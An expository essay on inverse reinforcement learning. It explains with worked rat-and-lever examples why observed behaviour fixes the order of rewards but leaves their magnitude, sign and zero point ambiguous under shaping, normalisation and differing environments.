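# What Observed Behaviour Reveals About Reward: Identifiability, Magnitude and Sign in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

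## What inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent can be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. The observer sees the situations the agent meets and the actions it takes, assumes that it acts more or less to maximise some reward, and tries to work out what that reward is. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover the costs a controller is minimising from the way it steers. Economists took up the problem in the 1970s to infer what people value from what they choose.

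A rat might press a lever for hours for several reasons. The most obvious is that the lever brings something the rat likes a great deal. The lever might instead bring a pellet that is only slightly nice, in a box with nothing else to do, or it might switch off a painful current in the floor. The rat might have learnt to press when the lever still worked and not yet have stopped, or it might press compulsively, without any pleasure. The record of presses could be the same in every case, even though the rat's welfare would be very different.

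### The agent's problem

We need a model of the agent to say how much of this an observer can untangle. The usual one is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in (light on, pellet in the tray), a set of actions (press, eat, groom), and transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. The model also has a reward function $r(s,a)$, which assigns a number to each state-action pair, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

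A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for acting: the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right],$$

and the action value is the same thing for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards:

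$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

Suppose that pressing the lever costs the rat some effort, a reward of −1. A pellet worth 5 arrives one step later, the rat eats it, and the session ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action value of pressing is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. Grooming instead gives an immediate reward of 0.5 and also ends the session. The rat should therefore press, by a margin of 3, even though pressing has the lowest immediate reward of its actions. An observer who assumed that the most frequent action was the most rewarding would wrongly conclude that the rat finds pressing itself more rewarding than grooming. Cao and colleagues regard separating immediate from future reward as the fundamental difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning, because behaviour reflects the sum of the two.

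### The observer's problem

In reinforcement learning, the reward function is given and the task is to find a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function from the environment and an agent's optimal behaviour in it. They treated both the case where the observer knows the entire policy and the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of recorded episodes.

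In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) describes the observer's data as a log of states, actions and next states, without the rewards. If the log is long enough and every state and action keeps coming up, the observer can estimate the policy and the transition probabilities by counting. How often the rat presses when the light is on gives the policy, and how often a pellet follows gives the transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues therefore assume that the observer knows both perfectly and ask whether the reward function follows. If it does, it is called *identifiable*. This assumption rules out ambiguity caused by a shortage of data and leaves only the ambiguity that would remain however long the observer watched. Ng and Russell had already found that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The set always includes the function that is zero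 everywhere, under which anything the rat does is optimal.

The observer also needs an assumption about how the agent's policy depends on its reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this assumption the behavioural model. Most of the literature assumes one of two kinds of agent.

The optimal agent always takes an action with the highest action value, computed assuming it will keep acting optimally. This model gives clean theorems but describes rats poorly because, except in ties, an optimal agent takes only one action in each state. If a rat usually presses the lever in some state, grooming there even once would refute the model.

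The noisily rational agent takes better actions more often, but not always. Its choice probabilities follow the softmax formula:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{b} \exp\big(Q(s,b)/\lambda\big)}$$

The sum runs over all the actions open to the agent, and $\lambda$, a positive number, is the temperature. Skalse and Abate put the inverse of $\lambda$ in the formula and call the inverse the temperature, which is a common source of confusion. In the example above, the action values differ by 3. At a temperature of 1, the odds of pressing over grooming are $e^{3}$, about 20 to 1, and the rat presses 95 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 3, the odds fall to $e^{1}$ and the rat presses 73 per cent of the time, with the same rewards. The agent's behaviour approaches optimal as the temperature approaches zero, and the two actions become closer to equally likely as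 it rises.

The randomness can be interpreted in three ways. In the first, the agent computes the right action values but sometimes makes mistakes, less often when they would lose more value. Economists mostly prefer to keep the agent perfectly rational. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that joins the two literatures, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that the economists' agent responds to passing circumstances the observer can't see, so a deterministic choice looks random from outside. In the third interpretation, the agent receives a bonus for unpredictability, measured by the entropy of its policy, in addition to its ordinary reward. The action values in the formula then include the future bonuses. Kang proves that, with matching units, the economists' agent and the entropy-seeking one produce the same distribution of behaviour, so an observer can't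 distinguish them from any log of states and actions. This is a first, mild example of the identifiability problems discussed below.

### Why the policy is not enough

If the observer already has the policy, the reward function does not help predict how the same rat will behave in the same box.

A reward function becomes more useful than a policy when the box changes. A policy lists what to do in each state, so if someone moves the lever behind a barrier, the list has no entry for climbing. A reward function, combined with the new transition probabilities, yields a new policy. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Stuart Russell with the argument that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function carries over. In a simulation described by Rawat and Rust, a four-legged "ant" that had learned to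 copy expert movements failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. Another that had learned a reward function from the same kind of demonstration found a new way to crawl.

Economists know this point as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so a model fitted to the old rules will give misleading predictions under the new policy. Denmark's tax on new cars, for example, has long been among the highest in the world, and it has varied so little that past data could hardly show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how economists instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other taxes. The results supported a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel. Such forecasts require the right reward function,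 because, as Rawat and Rust make clear, two reward functions that fit present behaviour equally well can give different forecasts once the environment changes.

The other reason to want the reward is to help the agent get it. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a system that performs a series of tasks for a person and receives a demonstration each time it surprises the person by acting worse than they would have. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google researchers inferred what travellers want from a route using 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Skalse and Abate rightly point out that any reward function that produces good imitation will do if the goal is only to imitate a demonstrator, but that it must match the demonstrator's real aims if the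 goal is to learn what those are. For example, a keeper who wants to help the rat should leave the lever alone if pressing it brings food, but should turn off the current if pressing it brings relief from shocks.

### Four things called "reward"

The keeper has gone from asking what the rat pursues to asking what is good for it. These questions are easy to confuse because people use the word "reward" to mean at least four things.

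In the model, reward is a function used to explain behaviour. Saying that a pellet has a reward of 5 means that the rat acts as if it were maximising a sum in which each pellet counts for 5, whether or not anything inside the rat corresponds to that number.

Reward is also a signal from which a brain or an algorithm learns. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate of each action value and corrects it after every step:

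$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here $r$ is a number that arrives after the action, and $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Behaviour can continue after the signal stops. Suppose the lever no longer works, so that the term in brackets is minus the old estimate (ignoring the effort of pressing). With $\alpha$ at 0.1, each press reduces the estimate by a tenth, so after six presses it is still above half its original value and the rat keeps pressing. An observer who assumes that the rat has finished learning will wrongly infer that the lever still gives a reward. The field's "reward hypothesis", as quoted in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, does not help to keep the two senses of reward distinct, because it equates goals and purposes with maximising the expected sum of "a received scalar signal".

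The third sense is felt pleasure. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) is the classic treatment of how it relates to choice. It separates *decision utility*, the weight an outcome carries in a decision, from *experienced utility*, its felt quality, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. The paper's example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally. The other gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast, and he gasps and snatches his hand away. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he uses either toaster indifferently. The two toasters have equal decision utility for him but very unequal experienced utility.

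Inverse reinforcement learning, fed with the man's choices of toaster, would find equal rewards. It recovers decision utility at best. (The snatched hand is behaviour too, and an observer who counted it among the actions would learn more. But the usual model has the agent knowing what its actions lead to, and this agent doesn't.)

Economists have replied to this sort of case that amnesiacs are rare, and that rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them, so their choices already reveal everything worth knowing about experience. Kahneman and colleagues answer with evidence from ordinary patients. Patients rated their discomfort every minute during colonoscopies that lasted 23 minutes on average, and judged the whole procedure afterwards. Their judgement had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the worst moment and the last moments, but only 0.03 with the length of the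 procedure. In a later trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many it was less painful than what came before. That half remembered the procedure as less bad. People choosing which of several episodes to repeat generally pick the one they remember most favourably, so they can end up choosing more pain over less.

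The last step treats the longer procedure as worse because it adds up the discomfort of every moment with equal weight. Someone who cares more about how they remember the procedure than how it felt at the time may reject that sum. Even so, the choice doesn't track the sum, so an observer who infers total felt pain from the choice will get it wrong.

Finally, there is the agent's welfare, or what is good for it. Pleasure is one candidate, but vaccinations hurt children and still leave them better off. Kahneman and colleagues apply their analysis only where a separate value judgement has already made experience the relevant standard, and they don't endorse Bentham's view that only pleasure and pain matter. Getting from an inferred reward function to an agent's welfare therefore takes at least one premise that observing the agent does not supply. It takes considerably more when what a creature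 pursues differs from what it enjoys, a distinction affective neuroscience draws between "wanting" and "liking".

### Order, size and sign

Even within the first sense of the word, "how much does the rat value the pellet?" combines three questions. The question of order is whether the rat ranks pressing and eating above grooming. The question of magnitude is whether the pellet is a little better than the alternative or vastly better. The question of sign is whether the pellet is good at all or only less bad than going without.

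The order of rewards is the easiest to recover, since an animal's choices reflect how it ranks its options. The size of the gaps between rewards is harder to recover because, in the softmax formula, only the gap divided by the temperature affects the odds. A rat with large gaps and a high temperature can therefore make the same choices as a rat with small gaps and a low temperature.

Sign is harder still to recover, and it involves two separate problems. One is where to put the *zero point*, the level that separates what is good for the agent from what is bad for it. Suppose the rat can live forever either with the lever, for a reward of 5 at every step, or without it, for a reward of 2. At a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 50 and 20. Subtracting 10 from the reward at every step, whatever the rat does, changes them to −50 and −80. The rat still prefers the lever by the same margin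 of 30, and Cao and colleagues note that adding a constant to the reward leaves a softmax agent's policy unchanged. But the shift turns a good life that the lever improves into a miserable one that the lever makes slightly less miserable.

Felt experience does seem to have such a level. Kahneman and colleagues compare pleasure and pain to hot and cold, two scales that meet at a distinctive neutral point. Someone who puts their hands in two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other, will after a while report that neither hand feels hot or cold. Different temperatures produce the same neutral feeling, which Kahneman and colleagues take as a natural zero. A record of choices between lever and no lever contains only comparisons, and comparing two options doesn't show whether they both lie above or below neutral.

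The other problem is determining the sign of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by −1, a *sign flip*, changes the totals to −50 with the lever and −20 without. The lever is now the worse option, but the rat still takes it. Arithmetic alone can't rule out the flipped rewards, because an agent that reliably seeks the lowest total under them behaves exactly like one that seeks the highest total under the original rewards. In the softmax formula, reversing the signs of both the action values and the temperature leaves every probability unchanged.

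Assuming that the agent is rational rules out a sign flip, unless the agent is indifferent between everything it could do. An optimal agent doesn't choose −50 when −20 is on offer, and a softmax agent with a positive temperature does so less than half the time. If the observer knows that the agent is rational in either of these senses, the only remaining question about sign is where zero lies. An observer who has to infer the agent's rationality from the same behaviour, as part of what later work calls a planner, must also work out whether the reward's sign is flipped.

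## Which reward functions fit the same behaviour

Even if the observer knows that the agent is rational, which rules out a sign flip, many reward functions still fit the agent's behaviour. The size of this set depends a good deal on the kind of rationality, and it shrinks when the observer can watch the agent in more than one setting.

### Optimal agents

Ng and Russell found an exact test of whether a reward function makes an observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for rewards that depend only on the state the agent arrives in. For every action $a$, the rewards must satisfy

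$$(P_{\pi} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0.$$

The vector $R$ lists the reward for each state, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $P_a$ and $P_\pi$ are the tables of transition probabilities for an agent that always takes action $a$ and for one that follows the observed policy. The product $(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state under the observed policy. Multiplying it by $P_\pi$ gives the expected value of the next state when the agent follows that policy, and multiplying it by $P_a$ gives the same for action $a$. The inequality therefore holds when, in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high under the agent's choice as under any alternative.

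The all-zero reward function satisfies the inequality because it makes the left side zero. A constant reward $c$ does too, because every state is then worth $c/(1-\gamma)$ and no action leads to a better state than any other. Multiplying $R$ by a positive number multiplies the left side by the same number, which can't change its sign. A pellet worth 5,000 therefore fits the behaviour as well as a pellet worth 5, as long as every other reward is also multiplied by 1,000.

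The conditions are linear, so any weighted average of two reward functions that satisfy them also satisfies them. Rewards that make every action equally good pass too, and so does any mix of these with the true rewards. To rule out complete indifference, Ng and Russell suggested choosing the rewards that make the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. But scaling up the rewards widens the margin, so the rule needs a cap on how large a reward may be, and that cap determines the size of the recovered rewards.

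Indifference is one trivial explanation of behaviour. Another is a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each state and 0 for anything else, which fits every policy that takes one action per state. Cao and colleagues mention a similar construction. On this explanation, the rat presses the lever because it likes pressing it in that state.

### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described a less obvious family of alternatives in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state. Then change the reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ as follows:

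$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent now pays the potential of the state it leaves and receives the discounted potential of the state it enters. Over $T$ steps, the additions come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The intermediate terms cancel, because the agent loses on leaving each state whatever it gained on entering. As $T$ grows, discounting shrinks the first term on the right towards zero. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the agent starts but not on its actions. All the action values in a state therefore shift by the same amount, so the agent's choices don't change, whether it is optimal or noisily rational. The argument doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it holds in any environment with the same discount factor.

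In the lever example, pressing had a reward of −1, eating the pellet 5 and grooming 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the state with a pellet in the tray has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of zero, the reward for pressing becomes −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the reward for eating becomes 5 − 10 = −5. The action value of pressing is then 8 + 0.9 × (−5) = 3.5, the same as before, and the value of grooming is still 0.5. We therefore cannot tell from this behaviour whether the rat dislikes pressing and enjoys the pellet, or the reverse.

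Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a special case of shaping. A potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state does it.

### Any value function will do

A noisily rational agent gives away more than an optimal one, since the odds between its actions carry information about how far apart their values are. For the entropy-seeking version of this agent, Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which reward functions remain. Choose any function $v$ you like, with one number for each state. There is then exactly one reward function, which they write as $f$, under which the observed policy is the agent's best policy and $v$ is its value function:

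$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

"Value" here includes the agent's bonuses for unpredictability as well as its ordinary rewards.

Half of the theorem follows from rearranging the softmax formula, which for this agent can be written as $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda\big)$, where $V$ is its value function. Taking logarithms gives $\lambda \log \pi = Q - V$. The action value $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so solving for the immediate reward gives the theorem's formula. A given value function can therefore fit only one reward function.

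Conversely, every choice of $v$ gives a reward $f$ that fits the observed behaviour. Substituting $f$ into the equation that defines the agent's value shows that $v$ solves it, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one. No other function solves it. Suppose one did, and consider the state where it exceeds $v$ by the most. Cao and colleagues show that the excess there is at most $\gamma$ times the largest excess one step later. The largest excess is therefore at most $\gamma$ times itself, which is impossible for a positive number when $\gamma$ is below 1. The same reasoning rules out a shortfall.

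Counting leads to the same conclusion. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The four action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy provides only three independent numbers per state, or 30 in all. The remaining 10 unknowns are the values of the 10 states.

The simplest case has a single state. A rat presses 90 per cent of the time and grooms the other 10 per cent, and neither action changes its situation. Let $\lambda$ be 1 and $\gamma$ be 0.9. The next state is always the present one, so the formula reduces to $f(a) = \log \pi(a) + 0.1\,v$, where $v$ is the value of the rat's life. If $v$ is +100, pressing has a reward of 9.9 and grooming 7.7. If $v$ is −100, the rewards are −10.1 and −12.3. The gap is 2.2 both times, which is the logarithm of the 9-to-1 odds. The behaviour is identical in both cases, so no amount of observation can show whether the rat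 finds both actions pleasant or finds both awful and mostly picks the slightly less awful one.

So behaviour alone puts no limit on the sign of the value in any state. Because the observer can choose $v$ separately for each state, behaviour also doesn't determine which of two states has the higher value. Suppose a rat can stay in its chamber or cross to the other one. From the left chamber it crosses 90 per cent of the time, and in the right chamber it stays 90 per cent of the time. This behaviour is compatible with a value of 10 for the left chamber and 0 for the right. With $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ as before, the formula gives rewards of −1.3 for staying on the left, 9.9 for crossing to the right, −0.1 for staying on the right and −11.3 for crossing back. Under these rewards the left chamber is the better place to be, and the rat leaves it because crossing brings a large reward. Similarly,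 a child spends little time at the top of a slide, even though it is the better place to be because the ride starts there.

An observer can exclude slide-like rewards by assuming that the reward depends only on which chamber the rat is in. One policy then determines the rewards up to a constant, provided the actions differ enough in where they lead. Here the right chamber must be worth 2.4 more per step than the left, but the left could be worth 0 and the right 2.4, or the left −2.4 and the right 0. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same ambiguity in an agent that moves from A to B, which may like B or dislike A.

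### Rewards that depend on what happens next

Cao and colleagues let the reward depend on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate also let it depend on the next state, which adds another kind of ambiguity. Suppose a press produces a pellet half the time. A reward of 4 for a pellet and 0 for no pellet averages 2, and so does a reward of −6 for a pellet and 10 for no pellet. The rat has to decide before it knows the outcome, so only the average affects its behaviour, and the observer can't tell whether it presses hoping for a pellet or hoping for none. Skalse and Abate call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*, after the symbol for the next state. The term also covers arbitrary changes to the rewards of transitions that never happen.

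They then classify what each standard behavioural model leaves undetermined about the reward. Two of the models describe noisily rational agents. The *Boltzmann-rational* agent applies the softmax formula to action values that assume it will act optimally from the next step on, while the *maximal causal entropy* agent receives bonuses for unpredictability. The same reward function generally produces somewhat different policies in the two agents, but in both models, two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

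A much wider range of reward functions fits the behaviour of the optimal agent. The observer can assign any value to each state and then choose any rewards that meet two conditions. For each optimal action, the expected sum of the reward and the discounted value of the next state must equal the value of the current state. For every other action, that sum must be smaller, by any amount. If the rat always presses, grooming might be worse by a tiny amount, by 3 or by a million. This assumes that the observer sees every action that ties for best. If the agent always takes the same one of the tied actions, the observer can't even recover the full set of optimal policies.

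All the reward functions that fit a noisily rational agent rank every possible policy in the same order, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. The agent's occasional mistakes make this possible, because they show how it ranks its second and third choices. Reward functions that fit an optimal agent all rank the same policies as best but, outside trivial cases, can rank the rest differently. This difference matters to anyone who wants to compare policies that the agent doesn't follow.

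Even for the noisily rational agent, the agreement ends when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities differ at all from those under which the observer learned the reward, some pair of reward functions that fit the old behaviour will be as far apart as their measure of distance allows. The measure runs from 0, for reward functions that rank all policies alike, to 1. Suppose we add 1,000 to the reward for a press that brings a pellet and subtract 1,000 from the reward for a press that doesn't. If half of presses bring a pellet, these changes average zero. If the chance of a pellet rises to 51 per cent, they average +20 per press, far more than the 5 that a pellet is worth.

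Changing the discount factor has a similar effect on shaping. If an observer shapes the rewards using $\gamma_1$ and the agent then discounts by $\gamma_2$, the potential terms no longer cancel. Each arrival in a state $s'$ leaves a bonus of $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$, which can be arbitrarily large because the potential can be.

These worst cases rely on enormous rewards that happen to cancel out, so they matter less to an observer with good reason to think that no reward is that large. Without such a reason, an observer has no guarantee that a reward function learned in one environment will work in another.

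### What a second setting adds

Some reward functions imply the same behaviour in one setting but different behaviour in another. An observer who has seen the agent only in the first setting can't reliably predict what it will do in the second, but can tell these reward functions apart by watching it there.

Suppose a second rat in the two chambers has the same rewards as the first but is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5. It will cross from left to right 77 per cent of the time if the rewards are 0 per step on the left and 2.4 on the right, and 99.8 per cent of the time if they are the slide-like ones. The patient rat behaved identically under both, but observing the impatient one fairly briefly would show which rewards are the true ones.

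Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Since both agents have the same reward function, the formula for $f$ must give the same answer for each of them. For every state and action,

$$\lambda \log \pi_1 + v_1 - \gamma_1 P_1 v_1 \;=\; \lambda \log \pi_2 + v_2 - \gamma_2 P_2 v_2,$$

where the subscripts stand for the two agents and $P v$ is short for the expected value of the next state. The observer knows everything here except the two value functions. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, that makes $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknowns. If the two settings are different enough, the equations determine the reward function up to a constant.

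*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for "different enough". The test stacks the coefficients of the equations into a matrix and computes its rank, which is the number of independent equations. With two agents, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is $2n - 1$; with three, the rank must be $3n - 1$. When only the discount factor differs, there is a simpler test. The observer subtracts the transition table of each action from that of a reference action and stacks the differences. The resulting matrix must have rank $n - 1$, as it does for the two chambers.

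The rank always falls one short of the number of unknowns. Adding $c$ to every reward raises the first agent's value by $c/(1-\gamma_1)$ in every state and the second agent's by $c/(1-\gamma_2)$, and both policies stay the same. A third agent or a hundredth would make no difference, because an agent that receives an extra $c$ at every step whatever it does has no reason to do anything differently. (An agent that can end the process altogether is another matter, since the extra $c$ then stops too.)

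In practice, the observer also has to know that the two agents want the same things and differ only in patience or surroundings. It's hard to see how anyone could know this about two rats, for example. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. Rolland and colleagues add that rank is very sensitive to small disturbances, so a matrix of estimated probabilities can pass the rank test when the true matrix would fail.

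Some rewards can't be identified however many agents the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an *exogenous* variable, meaning one that changes independently of what the agent does, such as weather, customer demand or stock prices. Suppose the rat can hear thunderstorms. If storms terrify it, every action value during a storm falls by the same amount, and the rat presses and grooms in the same proportions as a rat that enjoys storms. An observer could learn from its choices that it prefers grooming during storms, but not how bad the storms are, because the rat can do nothing about them. This seems to me the most troubling result for anyone interested in welfare, since a captive animal has little control over much of what happens to it.

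An observer can use a deadline instead of a second agent. If the session lasts a known number of steps, the rat's policy will usually change as the end approaches. Cao and colleagues show that these changes can identify a reward function that stays the same throughout, again up to a constant. The observer has to know the reward for the final state. The rat must also be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and its actions must allow enough variety in how long it spends in each state. In a box that alternates strictly between light and dark, the rat cannot reach every state in the same number of steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to every reward in the light and subtracting 10 from every reward in the dark would cancel out over each pair of steps starting in the light. If the rat started in the dark, the total would change by the same amount whatever it did.

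### Letting the observer choose

Amin and Singh let the observer design several environments and watch the same optimal agent in each. In their example, the agent always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square marked x. Square x may be the only rewarding one, or another square, y, may be rewarding too, with the agent passing through it whenever it lies on a shortest path. Moving the walls can show whether y is rewarding and how the agent trades it off against x, for instance that the agent will go to y instead when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

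If the observer can arrange any transitions, a short series of experiments is enough to place each state's reward on a scale from the worst state to the best. The observer first finds the best state by a knockout tournament. The observer pairs off the states, and in each state the agent can stay for good or switch to the other. Each experiment runs all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates, so 100 states take 7 experiments. Another tournament finds the worst state. For each remaining state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30 per cent chance of the best state, the current state's reward lies 30 per cent of the way from the worst state's reward to the best state's. The observer can find the point of indifference as precisely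 as they like by repeatedly halving the range of probabilities that could contain it.

Rewards inferred from behaviour in a single environment are much less accurate. In simulated mazes of 100 squares where the largest reward was 10, Amin and Singh tried 1,300 ways of inferring the rewards from one maze. Even with the best of them, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5.

The tournament and the gambles yield a scale on which the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1. Amin and Singh regard the remaining ambiguity as superficial, arguing that the difference between true rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) is only a matter of units. That's right if the goal is to predict choices. But rewards of (−4, −3, −2, −1) also become (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) on this scale, so a keeper can't tell from it whether any of the four states is good for the animal.

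The observer can recover the units, though. Amin, Jiang and Singh study a system that performs tasks for a person. They assume that the person's unknown rewards stay the same from task to task, while each task adds a known reward. For example, the unknown reward might include driving considerately, and the known reward might be for parking. In each state, the person can stay for good or move to a fixed reference state. The observer varies the known reward for staying until the person switches, and the switching point shows how much the person values the state. The observer can test all the states at once, and if every unknown reward lies between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations narrow each one down to a range of about 0.002.

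The known reward removes the ambiguity in scale. The method assumes that a stated bonus of 1 is worth exactly 1 to the person. But Amin and colleagues prove that two reward functions still lead to the same behaviour in every task if they differ by a constant. They fix the constant by setting the reward of the reference state to 0, and acknowledge that this choice is a convention.

A system may also not need to identify a person's rewards. If someone else chooses the tasks, and keeps choosing the same one, the system will never identify the rewards, but it can still learn to stop surprising the person. Amin and colleagues give a method whose number of serious mistakes grows no faster than $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of unknown rewards and $\epsilon$ is the loss the person will tolerate.

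### Assumptions in place of data

When no more data are available, researchers can narrow the set of reward functions by making assumptions about the reward. Shehab and colleagues do this for rewards that change over time, where the ambiguity is worse because every time step has its own reward function. One of their assumptions is that the reward changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, keeping the same reward function for as many steps as it fits before starting a new one. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes. Their other assumption is that the rewards are combinations of as few underlying features as possible.

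Preferring reward functions that change little over time can be a sensible way to estimate when an animal's goals changed, but it can't identify the zero point of the reward. Adding 10 to the reward at every step creates no new changes, so the shifted rewards are as simple as the originals. A preference for few features might favour one constant over another, but only because that constant makes the description shorter.

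Assumptions about features can remove the uncertainty about the constant. Rolland and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and no weighting of them gives the same nonzero number everywhere, then observing sufficiently varied agents identifies the reward exactly. If the features are pellets eaten and shocks received, a moment with neither has a reward of 0. That value comes from the assumption that only pellets and shocks count, not from the rat's behaviour. If the box is also unpleasantly cold all the time, the assumption is wrong, but the rat's choices won't show it.

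Economists usually take a more direct route and impose a *normalisation*, a rule that picks out one reward function from all those that fit. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, bring the common rules under one heading. Each of them fixes some average of the rewards in every state. The observer might set the reward of one reference action to zero, or make the rewards in each state sum to zero. They prove that any rule of this form leaves exactly one reward function standing. For the rat that presses 90 per cent of the time and grooms 10 per cent, the rules give:

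| Rule | Pressing | Grooming |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming has a reward of 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Pressing has a reward of 0 | 0 | −2.2 |
| Rewards sum to 0 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| The rat's life has a value of 0 | −0.1 | −2.3 |

The reward function in each row is the only one that satisfies that row's rule, and all of them fit the data perfectly. Whether pressing is good, neutral or bad depends on which rule the economist chooses. A normalisation selects one reward function from the set that fits the behaviour, but it provides no evidence about where zero is.

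In the last row, the reward of each action is the logarithm of its probability, since $v$ is zero and the temperature is 1. Van der Laan and colleagues show that switching from the true rewards to these log-probabilities changes the value of every policy by the same amount. If one policy would bring the agent 7 more than another under its true rewards (in units of the temperature), it also brings 7 more under the log-probabilities. An analyst can therefore work out how much better off the agent would be under a different policy without identifying the reward. But the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so anyone who took these numbers as a record of the rat's experience would conclude that it had never enjoyed anything.

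With more than one state, normalisations can also lead to wrong predictions. Suppose an economist studying the two chambers sets the reward for staying put to 0 on both sides. To fit the patient rat's behaviour, crossing to the right must then have a reward of 22 and crossing back a reward of −22. From these rewards, the economist would predict that the impatient rat leaves the left chamber more than 99.99 per cent of the time. If the rats care only about which chamber they are in, the true figure is 77 per cent. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore limit their result about differences between policies to the original transition probabilities and discount factor.

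These results don't require finite sets of states and actions like those in the examples. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the analysis to general spaces, including continuous ones such as the position of a robot's arm. For an entropy-seeking agent with a fixed number of steps, the reward is again identifiable only up to potential shaping, plus arbitrary changes in situations the agent has zero probability of entering. The paper also proves that for rewards built from a fixed list of features, the squared error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, which is as fast as can be expected. But this measure of error excludes any change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same, and more demonstrations don't reduce the uncertainty about those changes.

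A normalisation is informative about the agent when independent evidence supports it. An economist may have good reason to think that a firm that stays out of a market earns nothing there. Van der Laan and colleagues also mention that a separate dataset of recorded rewards could fix the average reward in each state. The zero point would then be as reliable as the recorded rewards. For a rat, someone would first have to find a way to record the rewards.

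## What the strength of pursuit says about the size of a reward

People can't record an animal's rewards, so they usually judge how much it values something by how hard the animal tries to get it. They count how often the animal chooses the thing, measure how much work it will do for it, or time how fast it acts. Each measure gives some information about the reward's size, but needs an extra assumption before anyone can calculate that size.

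### How often the agent chooses it

For a noisily rational agent, dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the sum they share. Taking logarithms then gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)}{\lambda}.$$

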